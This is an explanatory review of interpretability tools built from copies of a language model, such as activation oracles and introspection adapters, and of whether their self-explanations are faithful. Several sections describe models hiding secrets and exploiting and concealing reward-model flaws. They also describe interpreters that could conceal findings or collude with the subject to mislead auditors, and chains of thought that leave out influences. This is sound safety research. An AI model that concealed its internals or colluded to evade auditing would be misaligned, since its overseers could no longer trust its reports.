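# Collusion and inherited confabulation when a copy of a language model interprets its activations

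## How a copy of a model is made into an interpreter

In several methods for studying large language models, researchers train a copy of a model to take the original's internal states as input and describe them in plain language. The model under study is the *subject model*, and the trained copy is the *interpreter*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists "Models Interpreting Themselves" as one of six orientations in current research on the inner workings of neural networks. Safety researchers want such tools because a model can hold information that never appears in its replies. But the interpreter is also a language model, usually sharing most of its weights with the subject, and it can misdescribe the states it receives.

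In the party game Taboo, a player has to make others guess a word without saying it. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained twenty versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, each to give clues to one secret word without ever stating it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave these models the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and got replies that didn't contain the word. They also recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it processed the prompt. They fed these to an interpreter and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" In the paper's illustration, the interpreter correctly names the secret word, "tree". The interpreter had no access to the text of the conversation, and its training had included no model with a secret. It often names the wrong word. Given the activations from the whole prompt, it was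 right about one time in five.

### Activations and adapters

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running sum is called the *residual stream*, and its value for one token at one layer is an *activation*. By the middle of the stack, an activation contains a lot of information about the preceding text and about what the model is likely to write next. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. A Taboo model is trained not to write its secret word, but it must still represent the word somewhere in this computation to give useful hints.

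Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, to change how it behaves. Updating every weight is expensive, so researchers often train a *LoRA adapter* (for "low-rank adaptation"), which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ the corrected matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, the rank $r$ is their narrow dimension, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. At rank 64, $A$ and $B$ together hold 512,000. Removing the correction gives back the original model exactly.

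Karvonen and colleagues use this property in training. They switch the adapter off, run the model on some text and collect its activations, then switch the adapter on and train it to answer questions about them. One set of weights in memory plays both parts, and the adapter is the only difference between subject and interpreter. (Their version for Claude Haiku 3.5 is an exception: there they trained all the weights.)

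### One reading by an activation oracle

The interpreter in the Taboo case is an *activation oracle*, a model trained on activations paired with questions and known answers. To get a reading, the researcher runs the subject model on a prompt and saves the residual stream at one layer, normally the middle one, for some or all of the tokens. Using activations from the whole prompt works best for most tasks, but for Taboo it was better to use a single position, the marker that opens the assistant's turn. At that point the model has processed the request but has not yet written anything.

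The next step is to write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved vector, and the question, in that order. The placeholder is an ordinary question mark. For example, if three vectors were saved from layer 18 while the subject processed a film review, the prompt would contain "Layer 18", three question marks, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" It would not include the text of the review.

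The oracle starts to process this prompt like any other. After its second layer, the researcher's code intervenes at each placeholder. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the oracle's own vector at placeholder $i$, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the vector saved from the subject, the code puts in place of $\mathbf{h}_i$

$$\mathbf{h}'_i = \mathbf{h}_i + \|\mathbf{h}_i\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|}$$

The fraction is the subject's vector scaled to length one, keeping only its direction. Multiplying by $\|\mathbf{h}_i\|$ gives it the same length as the vector already there, so neither dominates the other. Vectors from different layers can have very different lengths, and this step removes the need to calibrate for each layer. The oracle therefore never receives the length of the subject's activation, which may carry information.

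LatentQA, an earlier method by Pan and colleagues, overwrote the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting after the second layer, but they switched to addition because the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

The oracle then runs its remaining layers and generates an answer one token at a time. The vector comes from the middle of the subject and enters near the bottom of the oracle, so almost all of the oracle's layers can process it. This makes the method powerful, but it also makes the answer depend less directly on the activation. The wording of the question and everything the oracle learned before it became an oracle also shape the answer. The oracle was not trained to express uncertainty, so it commonly gives an answer even when it has little evidence.

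Later recipes keep this outline but change the details. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, feed in activations from five neighbouring layers at once, strengthen the injection, and train on text that the subject wrote. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of the subject, each at its own matching layer. The original recipe is still in use, for instance in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), where researchers asked an oracle whether a model thought it was being tested or actually deployed.

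### What the oracle learns from

A copy of the subject without this training can also take injected vectors, a technique called PatchScopes, but it does much worse and performs near chance on yes-or-no questions about text. The ability to read these vectors comes mostly from training on about one million examples of three types.

In the largest group, which has 600,000 examples, the oracle is given one activation or a run of them from a web page or a chat log, and has to produce the tokens that came just before or just after. (The paper's main text gives a limit of 20 tokens for these stretches, and its appendix gives 50.) These examples need no labeling, so the supply is practically unlimited. Another 336,000 examples come from seven existing classification datasets, which the researchers rewrote as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, whether a review is negative, or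 whether a sentence is in the present tense. Two thirds of these use a single activation, because the oracle could often reconstruct a sentence from the activations for all of it and answer from the reconstructed text.

Only 64,000 examples, about 6 percent, resemble questions an auditor would ask. They come from Pan and colleagues' LatentQA dataset. The subject has a system prompt (a standing instruction, such as to talk like a pirate), and the oracle answers open questions about the assistant's behavior, such as its tone. Another model, which could see the system prompt, wrote the reference answers.

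For all three types of training data, the correct answer comes from a text or from a label on a text. No example relies on independent knowledge of what the subject was computing, because nobody has that knowledge for most activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the central limit of supervised interpreters, since it confines training to the narrow range of cases where researchers can obtain the truth. Oracles must generalize well outside that range to find a secret word that appears in no prompt, and a broader mix of examples helps them do so. Ten of twelve combinations of model and test gave their best results with all three types of data. With the total held at 400,000 examples, replacing some of the labelled questions with text prediction still improved most scores.

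The training is cheap by current standards. An oracle for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B took about 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

### Interpreters that need no question, or no activations

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. It consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the subject. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor predicts the original activation from those paragraphs alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because the verbalizer otherwise produces nonsense. They then train the two together to reduce the reconstruction error. This second stage doesn't require correct descriptions to train on, so the NLA can learn from activations that nobody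 knows how to label.

An *introspection adapter* works without transferring activations. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune 682 versions of one base model, each with a known behaviour, such as introducing errors when a user asks for a spelling check. The behaviours fall into eight categories, though the adapter for most of their tests used six of these categories. They then train a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these versions, makes it describe its own behaviour in the first person. The model that writes the report is $M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A$, where $M$ is the base model, $\Delta_i$ is the frozen adapter that implants behaviour $i$, and $A$ is the introspection adapter, the only part trained. A further round of training rewards accurate reports over invented ones. Afterwards an auditor can attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned version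 of $M$ and ask in plain English whether it has any unusual habits.

### Three things called a copy

Researchers describe all these interpreters as copies of the model under study, or as the model explaining itself. These descriptions cover three arrangements, which differ in how much of that model's training the interpreter inherits.

The oracle that reads a Taboo model is a copy of an earlier checkpoint. Researchers start from Gemma as Google released it, train an adapter on that model's activations, and apply the resulting oracle unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The oracle has therefore learned neither the secret word nor the habit of withholding it. Fine-tuning does shift the subject's activations slightly away from those the oracle trained on, a small drawback that *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes for an oracle that read models with hidden goals. Using an earlier checkpoint also separates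 the oracle only from what the subject learned after the two diverged, so the oracle still has any trait already present in the released model. Researchers know which checkpoint is clean when they study a laboratory model organism (a model given a known hidden trait on purpose), but they would have to guess for a production model that developed a bad trait at some unknown point in training.

In Anthropic's auditing test of the NLA, the interpreter started from the suspect checkpoint. The suspect was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fabricated documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit those flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the NLA from this model because they would do the same when auditing a production model. They kept the fabricated documents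 out of the NLA's own training data, but they note that its starting weights already contained knowledge of them. The interpreter therefore has the concepts it needs to describe the secret, but it also starts with the suspect's training in concealment. When it does name the secret, it may be drawing partly on its own memory rather than on the activation. For frontier Claude models, the same team usually starts the NLA from an earlier checkpoint.

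With an introspection adapter, the suspect model itself is the interpreter. All of its weights are active while it writes the report, including any changes from training against disclosure, and the adapter has to overcome the effects of that training each time. The adapter was trained only on other models.

In the Taboo example, an activation oracle was never trained to avoid the word "tree". An NLA started from the Taboo model would have begun with a tendency to avoid it, which later training may or may not have removed. A Taboo model with an introspection adapter attached still has that tendency.

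### Four ways to get the word wrong

Suppose the secret word is "tree" and the interpreter answers "moon". The auditor sees a fluent, plausible reply that at least four different faults could have produced.

The interpreter may have made the word up. Perhaps the activation held too little information about the secret, or held it in a form the interpreter could not use, and the interpreter filled the gap with a likely word for a guessing game. This is *confabulation*, a confident statement about an internal state that the state does not support, made without intent to deceive. Shenoy and colleagues saw it clearly when they attached an introspection adapter to a model with no implanted behaviour, and the model tended to report behaviours from the adapter's training set. Confabulation is harder to measure when the secret is unspoken. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction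 in Activation Explanations* (2026) counts claims that the source text contradicts or fails to support, which works well for claims about the text. But the source text in the Taboo case is a demand to reveal a word, and it supports "tree" no better than "moon", so this measure would count even the right answer as a confabulation.

Alternatively, the activation carries "tree" in usable form, but the interpreter has learned not to report it. This is a *blind spot*. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, produced blind spots by training oracles on the activations of Taboo models instead of those of the ordinary model. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at naming "leaf" while often still naming the secret words of other models. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could still recover the word from inside the oracle.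 Every oracle started from the same ordinary Qwen3-8B, so the omission came from the training data and was not inherited from a Taboo model's weights. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the omission served a purpose. These oracles were often confident in the wrong word, so a blind spot can look just like an invention to someone who sees only the oracle's answers.

*Concealment* is misreporting that serves a goal of the interpreter. An interpreter started from the Taboo model might still be playing the game, and answer "moon" instead of "tree" to keep the questioner from winning. A probe would not distinguish this from a blind spot, because in both cases the word is present inside the interpreter but absent from its answer. Better evidence would come from varying whether saying the word would undermine that goal. Given activations from a gardening article, an interpreter that is concealing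 the secret word has no reason to avoid "tree", whereas one that has simply learned to omit the word would probably avoid it there too. This test is suggestive at best, since a learned omission can also depend on context.

*Collusion* is concealment that protects the subject. Here the interpreter answers "moon" so that the auditor will clear the Taboo model. The two models need not communicate. If they share a goal because they share weights, each could independently decide to hide the word, the subject by withholding it and the interpreter by misreporting it. An interpreter that answered "moon" only to avoid being retrained would give the auditor the same wrong word, but this would be concealment without collusion because the interpreter would be protecting itself.

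## Why interpreters are started from the subject's own weights

An interpreter that shares no weights with the Taboo model could not inherit its habit of withholding "tree". Researchers could train an unrelated model to read the activations, but they usually start from the subject or a close relative, because sharing one set of weights saves memory and they expect a copy to read the activations better. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) made this expectation testable in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Their *privileged access hypothesis* is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

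Earlier experiments found that a copy of the subject interprets its activations better than a different model does, though much of this advantage seems to come from using the same internal coordinates as the subject. Later studies often find no advantage on questions about how a model will behave.

### Five models describe one

Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, as the subject. To get questions with known answers, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that breaks an activation down into a few directions from a large dictionary (about 131,000 directions for each layer). Each direction, or *feature*, tends to be active on one kind of text. For example, one that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might stand for city names. Neuronpedia, a public website, already had descriptions of these features. An interpreter received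 a question asking what a feature meant at a given layer, with the feature's vector in place of a word, and learned to produce the description. Training changed the interpreter but not the subject.

To compute the main score, another language model, the simulator, reads the interpreter's description and some text, and predicts how active the direction is on each token. The true activity of a direction $\mathbf{v}$ at token $t$ is its dot product with the subject's activation there, $\langle \mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{v} \rangle$. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activity, multiplied by 100. It does not compare the interpreter's descriptions with those from Neuronpedia because some of the Neuronpedia descriptions are wrong.

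The interpreters trained only on features, but the tests also included full activations from web text and differences between the activations for two sentences about different facts. Full activations matter most here because activation oracles and NLAs receive them as input. The table gives the scores and how closely each model already resembles the subject, measured by how well the two models' activity along the same features correlates on the same text.

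| Interpreter | Similarity to subject | Unseen features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject's own copy) | identical | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94% | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89% | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 54% | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | – | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
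| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | identical | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Description of the nearest labelled feature in the same layer | – | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

On full activations, the subject's copy scored 49.7, and Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size from Alibaba, scored 21.1. Llama-3.1-70B belongs to the subject's own family and has nearly nine times as many parameters, but in its basic form it scored 12.6. Both did worse than the subject did without any training, and worse than a simple lookup of the most similar labelled feature. The differences were much smaller on unseen features, so the other two models did learn the task they trained on, but they failed to carry it over to full activations, which were a new kind of vector for them.

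However, closely related models share this advantage. Llama-3-8B, the previous release in the series, did as well as the subject's own copy, and the instruction-tuned version came within three points. When Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Google's Gemma-2-9B as the subject, its instruction-tuned version did best. A judge model rated that version's agreement with the Neuronpedia descriptions at 57 percent, against 43 percent for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, so the hypothesis, taken literally, fails in that case. In both experiments, closely related models did better than unrelated ones, and among the Llama subject's trained interpreters, scores on full activations fell as similarity to the subject decreased.

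### What the projection does

Two models trained separately don't share a coordinate system. The thousandth number in a Llama activation doesn't correspond to the thousandth number in a Qwen activation, and the activations may also differ in length. An unrelated interpreter therefore needs a *projection*, a matrix $\Pi_\ell$ that converts the subject's layer-$\ell$ vectors to the interpreter's size. For the 70B interpreter, it turns 4,096 numbers into 8,192. In the basic version of the experiment, this matrix started out random, and the interpreter had to learn it from the same labelled features it used to learn to write descriptions.

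Li and colleagues also tried training the 70B model's projection in advance. They ran both models on the same web text and adjusted the matrix to minimize

$$\left\|\mathbf{h}^{\text{int}}_{\ell,t} - \Pi_\ell\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{sub}}_{\ell,t}\right\|_2$$

where $\mathbf{h}^{\text{sub}}_{\ell,t}$ is the subject's activation for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{int}}_{\ell,t}$ is the interpreter's own activation for the same token and layer. The matrix learns to turn what the subject computes for a word into what the interpreter would have computed for it. This step uses no descriptions, and it gives the interpreter no information about why the subject behaves as it does.

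Changing the coordinates raised a different model's score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, which closed more than half of its gap to the subject's copy. On unseen features the gap disappeared. The change should not have helped this much if the copy's lead came from special knowledge of itself. Every interpreter received the same vector, so the copy had no extra information about the subject's state. It could use the vector directly because its layers already work in the vector's coordinates.

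On Lindsey's (2026) similar reading of the wider debate in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, models are better at modelling themselves because they have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but this does not show that they are aware of their own processing. Lindsey also cites earlier work that found no "same model" effect beyond what a model's similarity to itself would predict.

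A gap of about 16 points remains between the 70B model and the subject's copy. It could reflect self-knowledge or a crude translation between the models. The projection is linear and pairs layers by number, so the top of the 32-layer model is matched to a point less than halfway up the 80-layer model. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes a map that learns which layers correspond. This map transferred a hallucination probe from one model to another better than the alternatives did, and it helped most when the models differed in family or depth.

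A reader built from a different model can do almost as well as one built from the subject if it gets much more training in translating the subject's activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) first trained an adapter on 469,000 examples to convert another model's activations into inputs from which a reader model could reconstruct the text. It then trained the adapter and the reader together on 950,000 questions and answers. When asked about Llama-3.1-8B's activations, a reader built from Qwen3-4B gave answers whose overlap with the reference answers was 0.274 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.286 for a reader built from Llama itself. The gap was largest for retrieving specific facts (0.265 against 0.295). The result supports the coordinate explanation, but it is weak evidence that an unrelated model could read a hidden goal, because the questions covered only the content of texts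 of at most 64 tokens.

### Less data, and a question about causes

The need to translate would also explain why a copy learns faster. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8 percent of the total, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 percent of its final performance at describing its own features. Qwen3-8B reached 35 percent of its final performance, which was lower than Llama's. With this small training set, Llama reached 77 percent of the level that Qwen reached with all the data. This is a strong practical reason to use a copy when correct descriptions are scarce or expensive. It is a weaker reason when the training data needs no labels, as with the text-prediction examples that make up most of an activation oracle's training.

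Li and colleagues also tested whether interpreters could predict the effects of *activation patching*. They ran the subject on "Paris is the capital of", replaced its activation for one token with the activation from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the next word changed, for example from "France" to "Italy". The interpreter was given the original sentence, the token, the layers and the inserted vector, and had to predict the outcome. Qwen3-8B predicted 64.0 percent of its own outcomes exactly, and Llama-3.1-8B predicted 54.1 percent of Qwen's. Llama predicted 48.6 percent of its own outcomes, and Qwen predicted 41.7 percent of Llama's.

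These figures fit the hypothesis in both directions, but a control shows that at least half of the copy's lead comes from something other than reading the activation. When each model was trained on its own outcomes without the inserted vector, Qwen still scored 59.9 percent and Llama 45.2 percent. Each predicted its own outcomes better than the other model did with the vector. This is likely because the copy completes "Paris is the capital of" as the subject would, mistakes included, and can often guess the outcome from the sentence. An auditor could easily mistake such a guess for a reading of the activation.

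### Li's case for introspective interpretability

In February 2026 Belinda Li, the paper's first author, published *Introspective Interpretability*, a broader argument for this kind of research. Li proposes that models should explain themselves to users in the ordinary chat, without special tools. For example, if a medical model diagnoses acid reflux mainly because the user suggested it, and is then asked why, it should answer that the suggestion influenced it.

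Li calls a model introspective if it meets three conditions. First, its descriptions of itself must match its behavior or its internal mechanisms. Second, the match must be causal. For example, training a medical model to be less swayed by users must also change what it reports about itself, and ideally training it to change those reports would also change its behavior. Third, the model must explain itself better than another model could with equal training, equal computing resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. This third condition excludes a model that only simulates itself and describes the result, because another model could run the same simulation.

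The main argument is efficiency. A model has direct access to everything it computes, while an outside interpreter has only what researchers pass to it and must also learn to translate it. Li expects other benefits too. A single model that can reason, use language and interpret itself might combine these skills to answer kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. A model with accurate descriptions of its own procedures could also act on a user's request to stop relying on a patient's gender, whereas an outside interpreter can analyze a model but cannot change it.

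How far the efficiency argument applies depends on the tool. An activation oracle receives only the saved vectors. If it is a copy of the subject, it benefits from shared coordinates but cannot directly access the rest of the subject's computation. An introspection adapter leaves the whole suspect model running and could benefit from both shared coordinates and direct access. The argument also depends on whether privileged access exists for the task. Li acknowledges that introspective methods outperform outside ones by definition, and expects the advantage to hold across many tasks. Li also warns that many explanations require no introspection. For example, anyone can see that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of".

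### Predicting what a model will do

A copy of the subject is clearly better than other models at describing the subject's activations and at predicting the effects of patching them. It is also better at predicting behavior in some studies, but not in others.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report the most direct negative result in *Would this change your answer?*. They searched a model's responses to real user prompts for unexpected behavior, and an AI agent then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 samples. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Each tested edit is turned into a yes-or-no question about whether it would change the behavior. The correct answer is yes if the edit made the behavior at least 50 percentage points more or less frequent,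 and no if the frequency shifted by 15 points or less.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 23,944 questions about its own behavior and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same questions about Qwen, then repeated this with the roles reversed. They tested each pair on about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions. Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and Qwen predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself. All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the transcript but had no training on these questions. Neither model had to read the other's vectors in this task, so one would expect a tie if translation accounts for most of the copy's lead elsewhere.

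That explanation is incomplete, because Li and colleagues found an own-model advantage with these two models on the narrower question of whether removing a hint from the prompt would change the answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none on hints in 2024 with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Alternatively, both models may still have been learning Qwen's general habits from such varied questions, and a private signal would emerge only with more data.

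Two other studies suggest that models have no advantage over other models in predicting their own behavior, and may do worse. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their own past behavior and predicted how they would act in new situations. Their predictions correlated with their actual behavior at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve models' answers to questions such as whether an edited prompt would change their answer. Scores rose in three model families, but tests across models gave no consistent evidence that the gains came from private information.

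A model does have an advantage when it explains an answer it has already given. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave such explanations to another model, which had to predict how the first model would respond to related questions. The first model's own explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even for Gemma 3, which has no separate reasoning trace to draw on.

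*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports the largest gap. Researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to also act as an observer that answers questions about its own conduct as an assistant, such as whether it lied or cheated on a coding task. The observer had an AUROC of 0.907, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is guessing). Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

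Those two outside models are a poor benchmark, though. GLM-5.3, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.828 from the transcripts alone, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.793 on the same task before any training. The training evidently suited the two outside models badly, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of sharing weights. The researchers leave open whether the observer introspects or has just learned a good model of the assistant.

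### Explanations that follow the current model

Training a model to explain itself also changes its behavior, so explanations collected beforehand may no longer be true of it. Li lists this among the open problems. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that the model can correct for this by itself.

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a cue were removed from the prompt. The cue was a hint in a multiple-choice question, a framing of a moral dilemma, or a stated role for a user whose request the model might refuse. All the training labels described the original model. A penalty for drifting kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones, but some changed anyway, so the labels for those cases no longer fit. Where the original and current behavior called for different explanations, the trained model's explanations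 matched its current behavior 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral dilemmas and 63 percent for refusals, even though no label had described the new behavior. They call this *introspective coupling*.

Activation patching suggests that the coupling arises because the model produces its explanation partly with the same computation that produces its answer. In the hint task, the patches that shifted the model's answer were largely those that shifted its explanation (a correlation of 0.89). In a model trained without the penalty, which showed no coupling, the correlation was 0.53.

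The conditions for coupling are less clear. When Guo and colleagues updated the labels throughout training and deliberately falsified some, coupling required about 70 percent of them to be correct. But coupling still occurred when every label described Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of Qwen, although the two models' correct explanations agree on only 53 percent of examples. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88 to 69 percent, but they still matched Qwen better than they matched Llama. Coupling therefore does not always require a high rate of agreement, and an experiment with different learning rates also suggested that other factors matter.

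Coupling extended to behavior the model learned during the same training. The researchers taught it fixed answers to nonsense questions without showing it any explanations for them, yet it explained its behavior on these questions correctly 90.5 percent of the time. This is better evidence of a private source of information than most comparisons between models provide, because an outside model could not have learned the new answers from the labels alone.

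Coupling ties an explanation to the model that writes it. With an introspection adapter, that model is the one being audited, which is what an auditor wants. An activation oracle or an NLA is a copy of the subject that has been changed by training, so it describes the activations of a model that differs from it. If coupling also occurs there, the copy may describe what it would compute itself where the two models differ. Guo and colleagues tested only questions about prompts and did not train models to read injected activations, so nobody yet knows whether this happens.

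## False self-explanations and whether a copy inherits them

Language models often describe their own processing wrongly, even when they have no apparent incentive to mislead. An interpreter that starts from such a model's weights may inherit the same mistaken account of how the model works.

### A sum explained the wrong way

The best-understood example comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which followed the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other worked out that the last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

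When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. They traced the computation in that conversation too and found the same parallel paths. The explanation is wrong and the error serves no evident purpose, so it counts as confabulation.

The evidence is strong for this one sum. But Anthropic acknowledges that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, even on short prompts, so the model could have done some carrying that the method missed.

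Other problems in the same work gave mixed results. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. If the prompt included a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that led to the hinted number. But when it computed the square root of 0.64, it wrote down the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and the researchers found that step represented inside the model. A reader who saw only the text would have trouble telling which steps were invented.

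### Hints that go unmentioned

Tracing takes hours of human effort per prompt, so most evidence comes from a quicker test. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers check whether the model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes before its final answer) mentions the hint.

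Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one test, they gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. This pattern influenced the models' answers, but the models didn't mention it in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

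Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on twelve reasoning models with public weights. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. Rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost double its earlier result, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a looser definition of acknowledgment. A second classifier put the overall rate at 82.6 percent, so the results also depend on the judge. These percentages are therefore poor estimates of a model's general honesty, and comparisons within one study are more reliable.

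Models acknowledged the hint 79.4 percent of the time when it supposedly came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 percent of the time when it was a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

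Young reads this gap as systematic suppression, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a keyword count. People answering multiple-choice questions don't usually list everything that influenced them, and a model may have learned the same convention. The count does show that the model had noticed the hint its final answer left out, since the hint appears in its reasoning.

The newest results come from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026), which tested fifteen open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also contained evidence of the user's political or ethical leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. This evidence was either a plain summary or raw material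 from which the model had to infer the leaning.

The researchers measured how often the answer followed the user's preference (the cue-following rate, CFR) and how often, in those cases, the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer (the verbalized commitment rate, VCR). The share of answers that followed the preference silently is then

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR}\,(1 - \text{VCR})$$

where UAR stands for unverbalized adoption rate. All fifteen models stated the decision less often when the preference arrived through a tool, although the text was identical. The drop was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 points more common with tools. All fifteen also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Difficulty in reading the raw material doesn't fully explain this, because a gap of 13 to 14 points remained after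 the researchers adjusted for how clear the models found each text.

Instructions helped little. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute all relevant information to its source, the gap between tools and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models mentioned preferences in the user's message less often. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

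A learned habit about what to report seems more likely than an attempt to hide the user's influence, because a model trying to hide that influence would have little reason to hide it more when the same words came from a tool. A copy would start with the same habit.

### Why explanations and computations come apart

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Its penalty for each token is

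$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. If the text contains a sum, the penalty falls when the model gives "95" a high probability, by whatever route it gets there. If the text goes on to explain the sum, the penalty falls when the model predicts what a person would write. Nothing in the formula compares the explanation with the route the model took. Anthropic suggests this as the reason for the addition case: the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but it had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic.

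Reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for good answers doesn't supply the missing comparison. Young recounts that when Chen and colleagues trained models this way, the models came to exploit hints more but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

If this account is right, false explanations should mostly sound like what a person would say, as the one about carrying the 1 does. Explanations should also be accurate wherever the model works as people do, which may be why its explanation of the square root was right. The account explains the hint results less well. Plenty of human text says "I followed the professor's advice", so a model has material for an honest explanation but often doesn't give one.

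To correct this, training needs target explanations that depend on the model itself. Li and colleagues write the penalty as

$$-\log p\big(E = T(\mathcal{M}, q) \mid q\big)$$

where $q$ is a question about the model $\mathcal{M}$, and $T(\mathcal{M}, q)$ is the answer found by running an experiment on $\mathcal{M}$. A model that worked differently would have a different correct answer, so a human-sounding story is no longer enough.

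### What a copy could inherit

No known study has traced a specific false self-explanation from a subject model to its interpreter. The argument that interpreters inherit these explanations is based on how researchers build them and on some indirect evidence. An interpreter's training starts from the weights that produced the false explanation and seldom covers how models think.

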